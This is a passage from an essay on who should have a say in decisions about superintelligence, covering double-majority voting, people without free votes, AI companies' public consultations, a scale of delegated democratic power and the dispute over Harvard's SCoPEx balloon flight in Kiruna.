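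A double majority protects against both dangers. WFM Canada (2017), a group that campaigns for world federation, proposed that a General Assembly decision should bind states if it passes the usual vote and the states in favour have, for example, half of the world's people. States that disobeyed would face sanctions. A decision could still pass with the support of only 25% of the world's people, because a country's whole population counts as in favour when barely half of it is. An elected second chamber alongside the General Assembly would reduce this distortion, since representatives from the same country could vote differently. The Czech president Václav Havel suggested such a chamber in 2000, with seats roughly in proportion to population.

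WFM Canada also described a formula that could combine population, economic weight and the equality of states. Counting economic weight would give extra votes to rich countries, including the United States, where the leading AI companies are. That would be hard to justify to people who face the same risk but own no shares in those companies.

Whether rules that make blocking easy favour caution depends on what happens by default. If a ban needed a double majority, states in which 1.7% of humanity had voted no could defeat it, and development would continue because companies may currently build unless somebody stops them. The same 1.7% could prevent development if it needed a double majority to go ahead. The veto in the last row has the same weakness, because the people most exposed to superintelligence can't stop it by vetoing if the only proposal before them is a ban. Founders who want to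 protect them have to settle what happens when no proposal passes, and this may matter more than how they count the votes.

### People without a free vote

The method behind the table assumed a free referendum in every country, which most people can't have. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) finds that the share of humanity living under autocracy has risen since 2005, when it was 50%. It is now 74%, or about six billion people, according to a summary by Democracy Without Borders. Four of the five most populous countries are on the list of autocracies: India, China, Indonesia and Pakistan. The fifth is the United States, where V-Dem Institute researchers find that democracy has fallen back to its 1965 level.

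A worldwide body that weights countries by population could treat these six billion people in several ways, and all of them are bad:

- It could let their governments vote for them. Autocrats would then hold 74% of the weight and could satisfy the population half of a double majority by themselves.
- It could leave them out until they can vote freely. The electorate would shrink to 26% of humanity, and just over 13% could carry a decision.
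- It could keep them in the total without counting any votes from them. No proposal could then win the support of half of humanity.

A partial solution is to give an autocrat's signature more weight on an agreement to pause AI development than on a licence to build. His people benefit as much as foreigners do from his promise not to train a dangerous model, but his permission for someone else to put them at risk should count for far less. For a licence, organizers could privately interview a random sample of residents, though the government might refuse to let the interviewers into the country.

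Children are another large group without a vote. UNICEF estimates that there are about 2.3 billion of them, or 28% of humanity. If only adults voted, a majority would be about 36% of humanity at full turnout and about 21% at 60% turnout.

Leaving out children also shifts power between countries. Nigeria has nearly twice as many people as Japan. But roughly half of Nigerians are under 18, compared with about one in seven Japanese, so the two countries have similar numbers of adults. Weighting countries by total population, as a double majority does, restores Nigeria's advantage, but only Nigerian adults would exercise it.

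Letting 16-year-olds vote would add roughly a quarter of a billion people but leave out the other two billion children. A ten-year-old has at least as much at stake as her grandmother, and will probably live with the result for longer. If the world put off an irreversible decision for 18 years, every child now alive who survived would be old enough to vote on it, though people not yet born would still need proxies.

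### One electorate or five

On most of the views that give affected or coerced people a say, a decision to build a superintelligence needs a worldwide vote. Not all five decisions about transformative AI need one.

A pause is different because people can end it. Suppose a few governments stop all large training runs for six months after a serious accident. They haven't consulted the people they bind, but after six months those people will still have their opinions and powers and can refuse to extend the pause. Approval after the fact therefore works fairly well. A permanent ban would need a wider electorate from the start.

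Who should decide on a model's release depends on whether the company can withdraw it later. A company can withdraw an ordinary chatbot from one country and leave it running in another, so national regulators can decide for their own people. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, anyone can copy them, and no country can withdraw the model for the others. If the model is dangerous, people everywhere have a claim to a say before its weights are published.

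Some of an AI's values can vary by country. Indonesians and Swedes may want different answers from a chatbot about religion or alcohol, and a company can accommodate both. A worldwide vote would be needed only for limits that protect everyone, such as a rule against helping to make biological weapons. But a single superintelligence with power over both countries would have to choose between their values where they conflict.

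Even a unanimous vote of everyone alive would not be enough to establish lasting authority, because the people it would bind longest are not yet born and could not vote. At most, the living could grant a mandate that expires unless later voters renew it.

### When the companies do the asking

Landemore would prefer citizens' assemblies in as many countries as possible, followed by a global one. But she fears there may not be time, so she proposes that AI companies begin by asking the world themselves. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and Google's Gemini and Meta AI have audiences of about the same size. No government or international body has ever been able to question so many people at once and hear their answers.

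Her plan has three tiers:

1. The companies' models ask people what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. Within months, they turn the answers into a draft "constitution" for AI, with the differences between regions left visible.
2. People discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems to moderate, and replace whatever doesn't survive discussion.
3. Countries hold citizens' assemblies and, where possible, referendums. A global citizens' assembly, which the UN could convene, then ratifies, amends or replaces the text.

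The result would not be legally binding. Landemore expects it to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments damage their reputations by ignoring. She also thinks a country or company that refused to take part could lose its place in joint safety research or in deals over chips.

The companies have already tried parts of this. In 2022 Meta brought together almost 6,500 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans for principles and trained a test model on them. Its answers were less biased than the standard model's in some areas. In 2025 an AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. OpenAI paid ten teams to develop ways of asking the public. Landemore, who advised on that programme, says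 it fell far short of what the company's reach could support.

These projects show that a company can collect opinions quickly, but not that those opinions represent humanity's. A billion users are about 12% of the world's population. Even if ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI had no users in common, together they would reach only about 35%. The 81,000 people Anthropic interviewed had all chosen to use its product, so the interviews left out people who refuse to use AI.

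The models that summarize the answers have their own biases. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with the results of a values survey in 88 countries. Some models were more secular or more individualist than any country surveyed. She would have several models work in dialogue, so that their disagreements are recorded, and rely on the later tiers to correct the remaining bias.

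The plan seems worth trying for questions about values, where a bad first draft does little harm, but it is much weaker for the decision whether to build superintelligence. Landemore argues that the first tier leaves us with something if time runs out. But if time runs out because somebody has built a superintelligence, the later tiers will come too late to correct the first. An unrepresentative survey would then be the only consultation, and a company could cite it as the world's consent. The company would also choose the questions, and could easily ask a billion people what they want from superintelligence without asking whether they want it at all.

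### How much power a consultation has

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scale for such exercises, modelled on the levels of automation in self-driving cars. It runs from L0, where a company or government decides alone, to L5, where that body has handed over a whole area of decision-making. The right-hand column applies each level to the decision whether to continue a large training run.

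| Level | What the democratic process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Managers decide alone |
| L1 | Informs the decision | An assembly gives advice, and managers do as they like |
| L2 | Writes a decision that stands by default | Managers can veto or amend it only under rules fixed beforehand |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | Managers must carry it out if they can |
| L4 | Starts automatically and binds | Any run above a certain size triggers an assembly |
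| L5 | Governs the process itself | Public bodies also decide when and how assemblies meet |

By this measure, the companies have handed over very little power. Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's experiment with principles from the American public arguably at L1. Anthropic used one of the resulting clauses to train a model that it released. The experiment could have reached L2 if the company had decided in advance how it would accept or reject the public's principles. Meta's forums on AI are also at L1. Meta's Oversight Board reaches L4 when it rules on individual posts, because those rulings bind the company. However, its members don't represent the users, and its advice on general policy is not binding.

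A higher level isn't always better. If the participants are badly informed, or someone can manipulate them, a binding vote commits everyone to a bad decision. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also assess the quality of the process, the organization's ability to bind itself, and public trust. They think the case for handing over a decision is strongest when it affects outsiders who can't reasonably opt out and enough is at stake to justify the effort and expense. Their examples include deciding which safety tests a model must pass before release.

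The framework doesn't settle who the voters are. Each process starts with a "constituent population", and the quality assessment includes how well the participants represent it. A binding assembly of 1,000 Americans would reach L3, while Anthropic's interviews in 159 countries were at most L1. A Peruvian might reasonably prefer the interviews, which at least could have included her. At L5 the voters might be able to widen the electorate, but a company or government would still have chosen the first electorate.

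Organizers could at least draw the first assembly from the whole world. A random sample of 1,000 people would contain, on average, 178 Indians, 176 Chinese, 42 Americans and 4 Peruvians, and drawing it would be quicker than registering billions of voters. A company could agree to be bound by the assembly's decision for two years, a kind of time limit that Ovadya and colleagues allow for at L3. The other eight billion people would not have authorized the 1,000, but they could reject the arrangement after the two years, provided that the assembly had decided nothing irreversible.

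### A balloon over Kiruna

People sometimes gain a say without any vote or assembly. In 2021 researchers at Harvard planned to fly a balloon from Kiruna in Arctic Sweden to test equipment for SCoPEx, an experiment on cooling the planet by scattering reflective particles high in the atmosphere. The first flight would have released nothing, but a later one might have released a tiny amount of material 20 kilometres up (Goering 2021, *Sweden rejects pioneering test of solar geoengineering tech*).

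Kiruna lies in the homeland of the Sámi, an Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, Finland and Russia. Nobody had consulted them about the flight, and according to *Dimming the midnight sun?* (2023), a study of the dispute, they learned of it from a network of Indigenous campaigners. In February the Saami Council, which represents Sámi organizations, and Swedish environmental groups demanded that the flight be cancelled. Their letter, described in the council's *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights*, warned that the technology could have catastrophic consequences. On 31 March the state-owned Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight. Harvard's advisory committee had also recommended a delay.

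In a later petition, *Support the Indigenous peoples voices call on Harvard*, the council accepted that the balloon testing might have little or no effect on the surroundings, but saw it as a first step towards making the technology acceptable. People who object to a training run could similarly argue that it makes the next, larger run more likely, even if it will hurt nobody by itself. *Dimming the midnight sun?* adds a reason to object early: Indigenous peoples have found that they can rarely stop a project once others have spent money on it.

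Frank Keutsch, who led SCoPEx, regretted that the council had chosen not to hear from his team or support a consultation in Sweden. The Christian Science Monitor's *Solar geoengineering Not in our skies say Indigenous groups* reports that he also noted support for the research among people from countries more vulnerable to climate change. That support is a serious objection to giving the exposed a veto. There are perhaps 100,000 Sámi, or about 0.001% of humanity. A farmer in Bangladesh whose land is flooding might have wanted the research to go ahead, but she had no say.

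It can also be unclear who speaks for the people exposed. On islands in western Canada, the council of one Haida community consented to an experiment that added nutrients to the ocean. The islands' other Haida community council had not approved it, and many Haida rejected it, so the boundary problem arose even within a single small people. Researchers in Australia had better results when they sought consent first. The local Indigenous organization agreed to their test of a way to brighten clouds near the Great Barrier Reef and sent an observer.

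The Saami Council had no legal veto, but its objection worked because the researchers needed a state-owned company's launch site, and both the company and the university cared about their reputations. An AI company that cared as much about its reputation might also yield to protests, but it depends less on any one site, and a rival could continue if it stopped.

Shaw and Stock's *An Update on SCoPEx* reports that work on the experiment stopped in 2023 and that Keutsch later gave it up. In 2022, a company had already gone further than Harvard ever did by releasing balloons carrying sulfur dioxide in Mexico, according to Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down*. The Saami Council, which had stopped Harvard's flight, had no influence over the release in Mexico.
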